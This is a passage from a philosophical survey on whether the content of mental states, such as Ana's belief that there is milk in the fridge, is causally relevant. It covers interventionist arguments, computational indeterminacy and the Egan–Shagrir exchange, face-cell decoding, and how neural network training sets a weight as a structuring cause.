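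Shapiro and Sober thought the critics had wrongly assumed that a cause must add something to the effect of its own physical basis. An experimenter does have to hold fixed any common causes of the belief and the walk. If Ana's hunger made her both look in the fridge this morning and head for the kitchen tonight, it could mislead us about whether her belief caused the walk. But the neural basis of the belief is not a common cause of this kind, so the experimenter need not hold it fixed. Heating a frying pan helps to melt the butter, even though no cook could heat the pan while keeping the motion of its molecules the same. Shapiro and Sober held that scientists should find out by experiment which large-scale properties have which effects, and that philosophers can't rule any out in advance.

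Their objection applies directly only to narrow content, since the case of Twin-Ana makes the experiment at least conceivable for broad content.

### Baumgartner's reply and the amendment

In *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, Baumgartner argued that Woodward's theory supports the opposite conclusion. Let B be Ana's belief, N its neural basis and W the movement of her legs.

1. If B causes W, then there could be an intervention on B that meets the four conditions.
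2. By the fourth condition, that intervention must be independent of any cause of W that acts by a route bypassing B.
3. N is such a cause. It moves her legs, and since N and B are related by supervenience, which is not causation, B is not a step on the way from N to W.
4. Nobody can change B without changing N, so anything that changes B is correlated with N.
5. So there could be no such intervention, and B does not cause W.

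Shapiro and Sober had treated the impossibility of the experiment as irrelevant, but it is decisive under the 2003 definitions, because something can be a cause only if an intervention on it is possible. Baumgartner, who did not think mental states are idle, took the argument to show that philosophers must revise either Woodward's definitions or the view that mental properties are distinct from physical ones.

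The argument applies more widely than Kim's, since it doesn't assume that physics is complete. Weslake notes that on these definitions no two variables could share an effect if one necessitated the other. For example, the temperature of a pan could not melt butter if the motion of the pan's molecules did. This result is a good reason to think the definitions are at fault.

Woodward denied in 2015 that the 2003 definitions have this consequence, and he favoured making an exemption for supervenience explicit. Under this exemption, an intervention on B need not be independent of N, and one need not hold N fixed while changing B. Someone who convinces Ana that the milk has run out then counts as intervening on her belief, even though her brain changes too. If she stays on the sofa as a result, her belief is a cause of her staying there.

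Baumgartner had already considered an exemption of this kind and thought that it begged the question. When an experimenter changes B and N together, the result is the same whether both move Ana's legs or only N does. The amended definition counts this result as showing that B is a cause, although the epiphenomenalist predicted it too. The amendment also conflicts with Woodward's principle that there is no causal difference without a difference in what one could manipulate. Kim had complained that a mental cause "must somehow ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and Baumgartner thought that the amendment did not answer him. Baltimore's *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach* (2010) also defends Kim.

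But Woodward's principle can be used against the epiphenomenalist, because it implies that two accounts do not describe different causal facts if they agree about the result of every possible manipulation. To insist that N moves Ana's legs and B does not, the epiphenomenalist has to rely on the idea that causing something means pushing it or transferring energy to it.

Weslake reaches the same result as the exemption by using a rule about which variables can go into one model. Under this rule, it must be possible to set any selection of the model's variables, short of all of them, to any combination of values. B and N break the rule because nobody could set N to present and B to absent. So no model can contain both, and N cannot count as a confounding factor in a test of B.

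The rule has some independent support. Experimenters control for a factor only if it could vary separately from the one they are testing. Sober had made a parallel point in 1999 about probabilistic theories of causation, on which C promotes E if C raises the probability of E in at least one background context X and lowers it in none:

P(E | C & X) ≥ P(E | ¬C & X)

If X includes a state that necessitates C, then ¬C & X has probability zero, and the right-hand side is undefined. Every variable is also logically tied to others. For example, a pill's dose in milligrams determines whether the dose is above five milligrams. If we had to hold all such related variables fixed at every value while changing the one we are testing, nothing could count as a cause.

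The rule does not help people who think the mind is not physical. If Ana's belief could change while everything physical stayed the same, B and N could go into one model, and the experiment that Shapiro and Sober called impossible would be possible. But if physics is complete, changing her belief in this way would not change how her legs move.

### When the belief makes the difference

Even if the belief is eligible to be a cause, it may not be one. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2008), List and Menzies worked out when a higher-level property makes a difference and when its physical basis does. On their account, a property makes a difference to an effect if the effect occurs in similar enough situations where the property is present, and does not occur in similar enough situations where the property is absent.

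Suppose Ana's brain could be in any of three states tonight. In P1 and P2 she believes there is milk in the fridge, and in P3 she lacks that belief. She is actually in P1.

| State of Ana's brain | Does she have the belief? | Does she walk? | Does she walk, if only P1 works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (actual) | yes | yes | yes |
| P2 | yes | yes | no |
| P3 | no | no | no |

In the third column, she walks whenever she has the belief and stays put when she lacks it, so the belief makes a difference. P1 does not, because she would still have walked if she had been in P2 instead. This reverses the usual exclusion argument, since the belief excludes its physical basis. List and Menzies concluded that whether a physical property excludes a higher-level one is contingent and cannot be settled by a general principle.

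The result reverses in the fourth column. P2 no longer gets Ana to the kitchen, so believing that there is milk is not enough, and the belief fails the first half of the test. P1 passes both halves. This would happen if P2 were the pattern for IN(LECHE, FRIDGE) while her desire remained HAVE(MILK). If P2 is too unlike her actual state to count as a similar situation, both the belief and P1 make a difference. Without P1, she would then have been in P3 and stayed on the sofa.

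In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake separates two exclusion principles. The first holds that if a neural property is sufficient for some behaviour, no distinct property that supervenes on it is a cause of that behaviour. The third column is a counterexample, because P1 is sufficient there and the belief is still a cause. The second holds that a neural property and a property that supervenes on it are never both causes of the same behaviour. The third and fourth columns are consistent with this principle, but the case in which P2 is too remote violates it.

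Whether content or its basis makes the difference therefore depends on how Ana's brain is built, which scientists would have to investigate. But it also depends on which situations are similar enough to count. Like Yablo's proportionality test, the account gives the belief about milk no role if Ana would have gone to the kitchen for any drink. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to List and Menzies's account and develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work. He also questions their claim that the exclusion principle is false when it concerns making a difference.

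### Broad content in two models

In the table, each brain state determines whether Ana has the belief. This is false if the belief has broad content. Weslake points out that nearly everyone who had discussed exclusion and interventions made this assumption, although most of the theories that lead philosophers to distinguish the mental from the physical imply that it is false.

If Ana's belief has broad content, her neural pattern N and her surroundings S together determine that content, M, but neither does so alone. This allows two models of her walk.

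- The first contains N, M and the walk. We hold N fixed and change M by changing S, for instance by giving her Twin-Ana's surroundings. She still walks, so M makes no difference.
- The second contains S, M and the walk. We hold S fixed and change M by changing N, for instance by persuading her that the milk has run out. She stays on the sofa, so M makes a difference.

These models are consistent. By Woodward's definitions, a variable is a cause if it passes the test in at least one model, so the broad content of Ana's belief is a cause of her walk. The first model shows only that content makes no further difference once we hold her brain fixed.

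Weslake thinks that this result is too easy to get. He considers a pocket calculator, a case from Haugeland and Michael Rescorla, whose states have numerical meanings because of their physical properties and the way people interpret them. We can build the same two models for the two-bit adder. If we hold the voltages fixed and read H as 0 instead of 1, the numbers change but the output voltages do not. If we keep the usual reading and change the input from 3 to 2 by lowering a voltage, the output changes. So by the interventionist test the numbers are causes of the output, which seems wrong to Weslake and to Rescorla, who has applied interventionism to computation in detail.

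Another of Weslake's cases shows that rejecting the second kind of model would be a mistake. When someone strikes a match in air, the presence of air is one cause of its lighting. If we hold the oxygen fixed and remove the rest of the air, the match still lights, but if we remove only the oxygen, it does not. This case has the same structure as the adder, yet air is a cause. Weslake concludes that interventionists still need to explain why models of this kind are appropriate for air and for minds but not for calculators.

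List and Menzies's test suggests one difference between the adder and Ana. Under the usual reading, each number from 0 to 3 has only one pattern of high and low wires on the adder's input, so the number never makes a difference that the pattern does not. If Ana can believe that there is milk in the fridge through several different strings, and any of them would get her to the kitchen, the belief makes a difference that no single string makes. But a calculator that gives the same answer to ½ and 0.5 would then also count as responding to the number. Some people would welcome that result, and others would reject the test because of it.

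### Maps that resemble what they represent

In these cases content is a further fact about a string or a voltage, and it is easy to suspect that the physical item alone is the cause. An inner map may be different, because it is useful only if it fits the place it represents. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that this fit is a cause of success.

They meant structural similarity, in which relations among the parts of the map mirror relations among the things mapped. If Ana's inner map has points for the sofa, the door and the fridge, the points need not look like furniture, but if the sofa's point lies between the other two, the sofa must lie between the door and the fridge. In Bernache's account of their argument, the cause is the degree of similarity between the map and its target, and the effect is how well the system performs its task. If interventions that increase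 the similarity improve performance, and interventions that reduce it worsen performance, the similarity is causally relevant by Woodward's definition.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski recognised the obvious objection that nobody can change the similarity directly. An experimenter has to alter the map or the place, so it seems simpler to treat the structure of the map or the place as the cause and leave the similarity out. They answered by distinguishing how a system acts from whether it succeeds. For example, Ana might be in the dark with a map that puts the fridge to the left or right of the kitchen door.

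| Her map puts the fridge | The fridge is | Do they match? | She turns | Does she reach the fridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | yes | left | yes |
| left | right | no | left | no |
| right | left | no | right | no |
| right | right | yes | right | yes |

The objection is right about which way she turns, which depends only on her map. It is weaker about whether she reaches the fridge. If we change her map to show the fridge on the right instead of the left, she fails, but if her flatmate then moves the fridge to the right, she succeeds again. An intervention on the map affects her success only by affecting whether the map matches the room. The objector can still say that the structures of the map and the room together determine the result. But List and Menzies's test favours the match over any particular pair of map and room, because there are two ways of matching and she reaches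 the fridge in both.

Bernache replies that this proves too much. Any part of a mechanism can stand in some structural relation to the conditions in which the mechanism works. If we alter the part, the mechanism may fail, and if we then alter the conditions to match, it will work again. For example, filing down a key's teeth stops it from opening the door, and a locksmith can fix this by adjusting the lock. The fit between key and lock is causally relevant to whether the door opens, but the key does not represent the lock.

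Gładziejewski and Miłkowski can accept this, since they claimed that similarity is causally relevant, not that everything with a relevant similarity is a representation. But that claim does not show that content is a cause. On Bernache's reading of them, a map differs from a key because it has the function of matching its target, and their experiment changes only whether the map matches. For content to be a cause, the function would have to make a difference too, and it is hard to see how it could, since a key that a locksmith cut for a door opens it no better than a key that happens to fit.

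## From 2012: whether computation is purely syntactic

Weslake left interventionists to explain why content should count as a cause in Ana's case but not in a pocket calculator's. Michael Rescorla, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already offered an explanation. He starts by rejecting the insensitivity premise, the claim that computation responds only to syntactic properties. In the 3:16 interview *Bayesian Models*, he calls the premise "an ungrounded philosophical dogma". He thinks Fodor and others failed to show that content matters because they accepted it. Anyone who accepts the premise has little room left to deny that content is causally idle, because the two claims are so close.

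A few philosophers had doubted before 2012 that computation is purely syntactic. In *Semantics and the computational paradigm in cognitive psychology* (1989), Dietrich argued that a correct account of computation requires us to attribute content. According to Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Burge held that a change in content may change which computation a system performs.

### Wanting water and wanting orange juice

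Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, develops his solution within an interventionist theory like Woodward's. In his example, a man wants a drink of water and walks to the sink. Suppose somebody manipulates the man so that he wants orange juice instead. He then represents orange juice rather than water, and he behaves differently. Because changing the content of his desire changes his behavior, that content is causally relevant on this theory.

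A calculator fails it, in Rescorla's view, because its meanings come from its users, who can reinterpret the display without affecting the circuits. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, where "intentionality" means aboutness. A person's thoughts have original intentionality. A thought about water, for example, is about water partly because of how it works in that person's mind and how the person has dealt with the world. So Rescorla accepts the insensitivity premise for calculators, and would presumably accept it for the two-bit adder, but denies that it holds for all computation. He leaves highly sophisticated robots aside.

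He also gives an example from the psychology of perception. In many successful models, the visual system estimates how fast something is moving by combining the signal from the eye with a prior probability, which is how likely it takes each speed to be before the signal arrives. The models give slow speeds a high prior. To see what this does, suppose with invented numbers that there are only two possible speeds, 2 and 6 degrees per second, and that the signal is one and a half times as likely if the speed is 6. With a prior of 0.8 for the slow speed, its probability after the signal is

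(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

and the average estimate is about 3.1 degrees per second. With a prior of 0.5 it rises to 4.4. According to Rescorla, manipulating the real prior does change what people see, and things look as if they are moving faster. The prior is a probability that the visual system gives to a hypothesis about the world, so the model identifies this cause by its content. It says nothing about the neurons involved, but the gas laws also explain a gas's pressure by its temperature without following the molecules.

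Rescorla seems to hold calculators and minds to different standards. He considers a change in meaning that leaves the calculator's machinery alone, but one that also changes the machinery when he turns to the mind. As Weslake's models showed, the result is the same for Ana and the adder if we make the same kind of change to both.

He can reply that anyone can decide that a calculator's numbers stand for something else, but nobody can change the content of Ana's belief without altering her brain or her dealings with the world. This difference is real, but it concerns how the content gets fixed, and a critic will still want to know what the content does once it is fixed.

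### Symbols that have their meanings built in

Fodor thought of mental symbols as pieces of syntax that may also acquire meanings, as a row of strokes can come to stand for a number. Rescorla's answer depends on the claim that nothing in the definition of a Turing machine requires symbols to work this way. The definition has the machine read and write symbols, but doesn't specify what makes two marks count as the same symbol, so one can sort symbols by shape or by what they represent.

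His paper *From Ockham to Turing* explores the second option, which he calls "semantically permeated" computation. On this view, the symbol for milk in Ana's head would not be the same symbol if it didn't represent milk. Twin-Ana, whose neurons are in the same pattern, has a different symbol. The rule that sends Ana to the fridge applies when her belief and desire contain the same symbol, which here means a symbol for the same thing. The rule is then stated partly in terms of her belief's content.

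Rescorla agrees with Fodor that the mind computes over representations, and he finds a language of thought plausible for beliefs and desires, but he sees no evidence of one in perception, the control of movement or navigation. A rat's inner map probably has nothing like "not" or "or" in it, and he finds no uninterpreted syntax in that research either. Robots use the same sort of map to work out where they are, by calculating over possible layouts of their surroundings. A robot can't manipulate a layout, only symbols that represent one, so he thinks we can't fully understand what it is computing without knowing what the symbols represent.

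One can fairly object that sorting symbols in a new way doesn't change what the parts of a brain respond to. Ana's neurons and Twin-Ana's do the same things, whatever we call the symbols. Rescorla could say that the same is true of syntax, since neurons don't respond to strings as such either. But a neural pattern, together with the way the rest of the brain uses it, at least determines which string is present, but not which broad content it has.

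### Whether neural structure is all in the head

In *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, Carrie Figdor (2008) questions the assumption behind this asymmetry. She distinguishes two things that people call syntax: the role a symbol plays under the rules, such as being a noun, and the physical structure that lets the mechanism handle it, such as a pattern of firing. She grants that a symbol has effects only through this physical structure, or through what supervenes on it. But O'Brien's clash also depends on the assumption that the structure is intrinsic, and she thinks people believe this because they picture a mental symbol as a molecule, made of parts in a fixed arrangement. Some chemists doubt that a molecule's structure is intrinsic. On the classical picture, a carbon nucleus in the middle of a rotating molecule moves differently from one at the edge, even if the molecule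 is alone in the universe. But quantum mechanics does not allow identical particles in a system to have different physical descriptions. Woolley argued in 1978 that the differences chemists observe arise from the molecule's interaction with its environment. If so, a molecule has its familiar structure only because other things are around it. Chemists have not settled the question, but nobody doubts that molecular structure has effects.

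Her other example is the map of the brain. In 1909 Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by cell structure. Neuroscientists now also classify areas by what they do, so they speak of an area for colour, an area for motion and a "fusiform face area". They describe these functions partly in terms of things outside the skull.

Figdor concludes only that the computational theory is compatible with broad content having effects, and that whether it has them is an empirical matter. Even this conclusion may be too strong. The same kinds of molecules and fields surround Ana's neurons and Twin-Ana's, so the two women could have the same neural structure even if that structure were extrinsic. For broad content to supervene on it, the structure would have to vary with whether the white liquid is milk. The names of brain areas do depend on what is outside the brain, but only because of how scientists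 classify them. If the face area had developed in a world of masks, scientists might call it the mask area, but its cells could still pass on the same signals.

Other philosophers have wanted to identify the vehicles of computation partly by the environment. Rescorla (2024), in *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, lists Horowitz, Bontly and Shea, whose reasons differ somewhat from his own.

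### One device, two gates

Oron Shagrir argues that content plays a role without disputing the insensitivity premise. He asks what determines which computation a physical system performs. He imagines a circuit with two inputs and one output, each of which can be at a low voltage (1–2 volts), a medium one (3–4) or a high one (5–6). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and any other combination gives a medium output.

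Now suppose we want to describe the circuit with only two values, 0 and 1. We have to count medium voltages as one or the other.

| Inputs | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
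| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If medium counts as 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the circuit is an AND gate. If medium counts as 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the circuit is an OR gate. Both descriptions are correct for every pair of inputs. We can also keep all three values and say that the circuit computes neither function. Philosophers call this computational indeterminacy.

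The adder's indeterminacy was simpler. The grouping of voltages stays the same, but swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns any AND gate into an OR gate. In Shagrir's circuit, the physics doesn't even settle which voltages belong together, so it doesn't settle what the circuit's symbols are. This is awkward for anyone who thinks a machine has its syntax independently of any meaning we give it.

### From indeterminacy to relevance

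Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, grant that computation may be insensitive to content. They deny that content is therefore causally irrelevant, and they base the denial on indeterminacy. Shagrir's circuit suggests how there could be room between the two claims. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, holds that what a system's states represent determines which mathematical function it computes. With that as a premise, one could argue as follows:

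1. The function that a system computes is relevant to what the system does.
2. The system's physical make-up can leave open which function it computes.
3. Where it does, the content of the system's states settles the matter.
4. So content can be relevant to what the system does, even if no step of the computation responds to content.

Compare a committee of two whose members can vote for a motion, vote against it or abstain. The secretary records "carried" if both are for, "lost" if both are against, and "split" otherwise. Under one standing order a split vote defeats the motion, and under another it passes. The secretary counts hands in the same way under both, and doesn't need to know which is in force. But if the vote on buying a new boiler is split, the standing order determines whether the committee buys one.

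The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument. The standing order matters because somebody later consults it and acts on it. But if Shagrir's circuit drives a robot arm, and a medium output lifts the arm by 60 degrees, the arm will rise by 60 degrees whether we count medium as 0 or as 1. Content would settle only whether this counts as moving or as staying put. Step 1 is therefore doubtful if "what the system does" means how far the arm goes, and more plausible if it means which kind of action the arm performs. Stich's critics similarly said that we classify behaviour by its objects.

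Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral on exactly how higher-level causes are linked to physical ones. So even if they are right that insensitivity doesn't imply irrelevance, Kim's exclusion argument still needs an answer.

### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan thinks that content has no such role. She accepts that representational vehicles exist and cause behaviour, but she distinguishes their mathematical content from their cognitive content, which concerns things like edges, faces and milk. She holds that only the mathematical content belongs to the theory.

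Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, illustrates this with David Marr's theory of early vision, published in 1982. One of its components finds sharp changes of brightness in the image on the retina. In a simplified one-dimensional version, suppose the brightness at six neighbouring points is 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. Adding the values of each inner point's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes between the third point and the fourth, which is where the brightness jumps. Marr's filter does this in two dimensions and also smooths the image. It computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian.

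Like Marr, Egan takes the mathematical description to be the important one. The filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently and the changes did not correspond to the edges of things. She makes a similar point about reaching for an object. According to one theory, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. If the hand is at (10, 20) and a cup at (40, 60), in centimetres, the hand has to move by (30, 40). A mariner who knows the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction.

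Talk of edges and cups is then what Egan (2010), in *Computational models*, calls a gloss on the computational description. The gloss connects the mathematics with the abilities that people wanted to understand. Egan considers it useful, even indispensable, but doesn't think it explains how the system works.

### The exchange of 2025

Shagrir objected that if cognitive content determines which function a system computes, and cognitive content is only a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too. Egan can't accept that, because she thinks computational structures are as real as maps and written texts.

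Shagrir's example is a gate, S, that connects two pressure sensors, on the left and right sides of a robot's grasping surface, to the arm that moves the surface. S gives a low output only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, a high input represents pressure on its sensor's side, and a high output represents pressure on at least one side. We would explain what the arm does by saying that S computes OR. In the other set-up, a low input represents pressure, and a low output represents pressure on both sides. We would now say that the same gate computes AND. Shagrir thinks the difference lies in what the voltages represent.

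Egan replied in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference lies in the voltages. How S responds to a given input is a fact about its internal organisation. Which inputs it gets depends on the sensors, which is a causal fact about its surroundings, not a semantic one. She argues that once we have said how S behaves under each input, content has nothing left to determine.

This is a good answer for gate S, because the two set-ups are wired differently and the wiring accounts for the arm's movements. It works less well for the circuit with three voltages. There the sensors, the circuit and the arm can stay the same, and the question is whether a lift of 60 degrees counts as a movement. Shagrir mentions that one can extend the indeterminacy to a whole system in this way. Egan could say that the circuit computes a function with three values. Gualtiero Piccinini has proposed a rule to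 that effect, that a system usually performs the computation that uses all the differences it can register. But engineers do not always build systems this way. The arithmetic unit of a computer chip has more inputs than most of its tasks need, because some inputs serve only to select the task.

### Functions instead of contents

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, whom Shagrir cites among his opponents, proposed in 2025 that a system's function in its environment can settle what it computes. By "function" they mean roughly what it evolved to do, as hearts evolved to pump blood. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors that can each register no light, dim light or bright light. It drifts if both register none, swims upward if both register bright light, and otherwise swims sideways, so it has the same structure as Shagrir's circuit.

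If the plankton's ancestors did well because they rose towards food near the surface when the light was bright on both sides, then what matters is whether the plankton moves upward, and its visual system computes AND. If they did well because any light at all made them move away from crowds of competitors, then what matters is whether it makes either kind of movement rather than drifting, and the system computes OR. If both behaviours helped, the system can compute both. Fresco and his colleagues consider such distant functions only when facts closer to the system leave open what it computes.

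Having a function is not enough for having content, since hearts and wings have functions but represent nothing. If the proposal works, step 3 of the argument from indeterminacy is unnecessary, and one of the main reasons for thinking that computation involves content is lost. Its supporters add that it is compatible with a semantic view of computation but does not require one. Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, also denies that one has to choose between causal and semantic accounts of computation.

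Fresco and his colleagues accept that the proposal makes computation depend on history and surroundings. If some plankton drift to another ocean, where the rest of their nervous system does not use the visual system's output as an AND gate, the visual system no longer computes AND, although nothing inside it has changed. An accidental physical duplicate of a part that uses the output would also fail to make the system compute what the original part made it compute. Broad content depends on history and surroundings in much the same way, so someone who dismisses content because internal duplicates can differ in it would have to dismiss computation too.

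One can also treat the problem as an ordinary one of evidence. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, examine how researchers identify and justify computational descriptions in practice, and compare the difficulty with cases in which the data fit more than one theory. This approach may help scientists decide which description to adopt, but whether that description identifies a cause is a separate question.

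### Faces in the brain

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content by Egan's own standards. As he reconstructs her view, content belongs in a scientific explanation only if it is both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential if scientists identify a state partly by its content, so that changing the content would change the system itself. It is naturalistic if a definite relation between the state and the world, rather than the scientist's convenience, fixes the content. Egan thinks content fails both conditions. On her view, a researcher who says that some cells represent faces could just as well have said "face-like shapes" or "two dots above a curved line", and chooses "faces" because readers will see the point.

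Heemskerk's counterexample is a study of face recognition that Le Chang and Doris Tsao published in 2017. They recorded from cells in macaque monkeys that respond selectively to faces, and described each face as a point in a space with 50 dimensions, which capture its shape and appearance. Each cell turned out to fire roughly in proportion to the face's position along one particular line through that space:

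firing rate ≈ a × (w · f) + b

where f is the face, w is the direction of the cell's line, and a and b are constants. With only two dimensions, and a line in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the faces (5, 0) and (1, 3) both have the position 3. They would look different to us, but the cell cannot tell them apart. A group of cells with different lines can, and Chang and Tsao reconstructed the faces the monkeys had seen from the activity of about 200 cells.

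Heemskerk argues that this work identifies neural states by their contents in just the way Egan asks for. He also argues that the contents are fixed by encoding (how the cells respond to faces) and decoding (how the faces can be recovered from those responses). What the system can discriminate and decode limits what anyone can say it represents, so the researchers can't choose a label for its appeal to readers.

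The study makes it hard to claim that such contents are only a matter of presentation. But Egan can accept everything Chang and Tsao measured and reply, as she did to Shea, that the correlations provide the explanation. Heemskerk has to show that calling the correlations content adds something to that explanation.

Much also depends on what counts as changing "the system itself". Heemskerk counts any change in how well the system does its task or in how it has to do it. Suppose the cells kept firing as before but stood for different features, because the faces around the monkey had changed. The monkey would start to mistake one individual for another, so by Heemskerk's test the change of content would have changed the system. But this is a change in how often the monkey is right. On any given occasion, the same firing would still send its hand to the same place.

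## The 2020s: training as a structuring cause in neural networks

Chang and Tsao could record from only a small sample of the cells in a monkey's brain, but researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and record every step of its training. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the incoming numbers are 3 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the unit passes on 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A large language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, passes them through many layers, and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next.

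The 3 might stand for cartons of milk or for degrees of frost, and the unit would pass on 0.5 either way. So the insensitivity premise seems to hold for networks too, with numerical values in place of shapes. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors mean anything at all. They start from a puzzle that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised about symbols in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up any string of marks but will find only more marks. A language model seems to be in the same position with its vectors. Even if the vectors do have content, it is still unclear what that content could cause.

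### One set of weights for every fact

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that a network may contain nothing that could be a belief. They held that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate items, which a person can gain or lose one at a time and which cause particular thoughts and actions. If Ana has two reasons to go to the kitchen, the milk and the phone, we assume there is a fact about which of them made her go.

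Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a network with 16 input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit, which learned to sort 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" into true and false. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The second network's weights differed from the first's throughout, and they could find no part of it that stored the extra fact. Since every weight helped with every sentence, it made no sense to ask which stored fact had produced a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, people have no beliefs of the kind everyday psychology describes.

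The conclusion is conditional, and the network was tiny. With only four middle units for 16 sentences, the weights were bound to serve several functions at once. The argument also concerns weights, whereas the cause of a current answer is more plausibly a pattern of activation. Ramsey and his colleagues had considered this and replied that such patterns are temporary, whereas Ana still believes that there is milk in the fridge when she is asleep. That is a good reason not to identify her standing belief with an activation pattern. But a passing thought about the milk is presumably what gets her off the sofa, and that thought could be an activation pattern.

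So the argument leaves open whether a large network's patterns for different contents are separate or overlap. The physicist Rhee (2026) points out in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that a network with a limited number of units has to spread each item over many of them and may have to store several items in the same units.

### How a correlation sets a weight

Engineers set a network's weights indirectly, by choosing a loss, which is a number that measures how far the output is from a target, and using gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss. This makes training a candidate for what Dretske calls a structuring cause, the role the electrician plays in his example. In his account, what a state indicated in the past explains why it now has the effect it has.

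Consider a single unit whose activation h is always +1 or −1. The target y is also +1 or −1, and h agrees with y in 90 per cent of the training examples. The output is vh, where v is a weight that starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − vh)². Its slope with respect to v is −(y − vh)h, which equals −(yh − v) because h² is always 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent is therefore

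new v = v + 0.1 × (yh − v)

The product yh is +1 when h and y agree and −1 when they don't, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The expected value of v is 0.08 after one step, 0.152 after two, and 0.8 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n. This approaches 0.8, although single examples keep moving v slightly up and down.

| How often h agrees with y | Average of yh | v after 1 step | v after 10 steps | Where v settles |
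|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −0.08 | −0.52 | −0.8 |

A unit that is right only half the time gains no influence on the output, and a unit that is usually wrong ends up with a negative weight, so the network uses it in reverse. By Woodward's test, the correlation between h and y is a cause of v, because changing the correlation during training would change the weight. Once training stops, changes in the correlation no longer affect the output. With v at 0.8, an h of +1 gives an output of 0.8 even if h no longer tracks anything. The correlation is a structuring cause because it shaped the weight, and the activation is the triggering cause because it produces the output through that weight.

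The case differs from Dretske's rat in two ways. First, h indicates nothing by his definition, because it is sometimes wrong, yet it gains influence. This favours Shea's looser notion of carrying information. Second, the rat had a state that indicated the light before any training, whereas in a network with several layers training also shapes what h responds to. Suppose h is wx, where x is an input that agrees with y 90 per cent of the time, and w and v both start at 0.1. The first step raises both, on average, to 0.1079. h's response to x and its effect on the output strengthen together, because the change in each weight is proportional to the size of the other. Dretske's critics complained that a state acquires its meaning only by acquiring its effect. In deeper networks, even what a state carries information about depends partly on the effect it is acquiring.

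### Steps that fit one content

Shea has offered a reason to think that content matters more to explaining a neural network than to explaining a logic machine. Ana's rule finds whatever she wants, so it would work just as well for keys as for milk. A basic deep network, by contrast, learns many separate responses, as Shea (2021) describes in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. It outputs "train" for pictures in one region of the space of possible inputs and "cherry" for pictures in another. We can learn almost nothing about the correct response to the second group from the correct response to the first. Shea calls such steps content-specific.

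Shea acknowledges that the individual units all follow one principle, since each multiplies, adds and applies its rule. But he locates the network's representations in patterns of activation across a whole layer, and no common principle governs the steps from one pattern to the next. This style of computation is fast, but new training can undo what the network learned earlier. In the toy case, if h began to agree with y only 10 per cent of the time, further training would move v from 0.8 towards −0.8, and the network would lose what it had learned first. Some newer systems add a separate memory, which allows steps that work in the same way whatever the content. Shea thinks that human reasoning combines both kinds of computation.

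We can explain why modus ponens is a good rule without saying what A and B mean. But to explain why a pattern of activation in a network leads to "cherry", we have to mention cherries, or at least pictures that people labelled "cherry". So an explanation of a content-specific step has to cite content, or something close to it. This doesn't show that the step responds to content. Block's look-up table consists entirely of content-specific steps, yet the machine that searches it only matches strings. In a network, too, the same numbers would lead to "cherry" even if the training pictures had shown wax fruit.

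### From correlation to content

The toy case shows that training can give a unit its influence because the unit correlates with something. Having content takes much more than correlation, though, and several features of training make it difficult to get from correlation to content.

Gradient descent works only with numbers. The target y might be +1 when it rained, or +1 when a card was red. If the two sets of examples contain the same numbers, training produces the same weight v. Only the source of the numbers connects the weight with rain, and the weight contains no record of that source.

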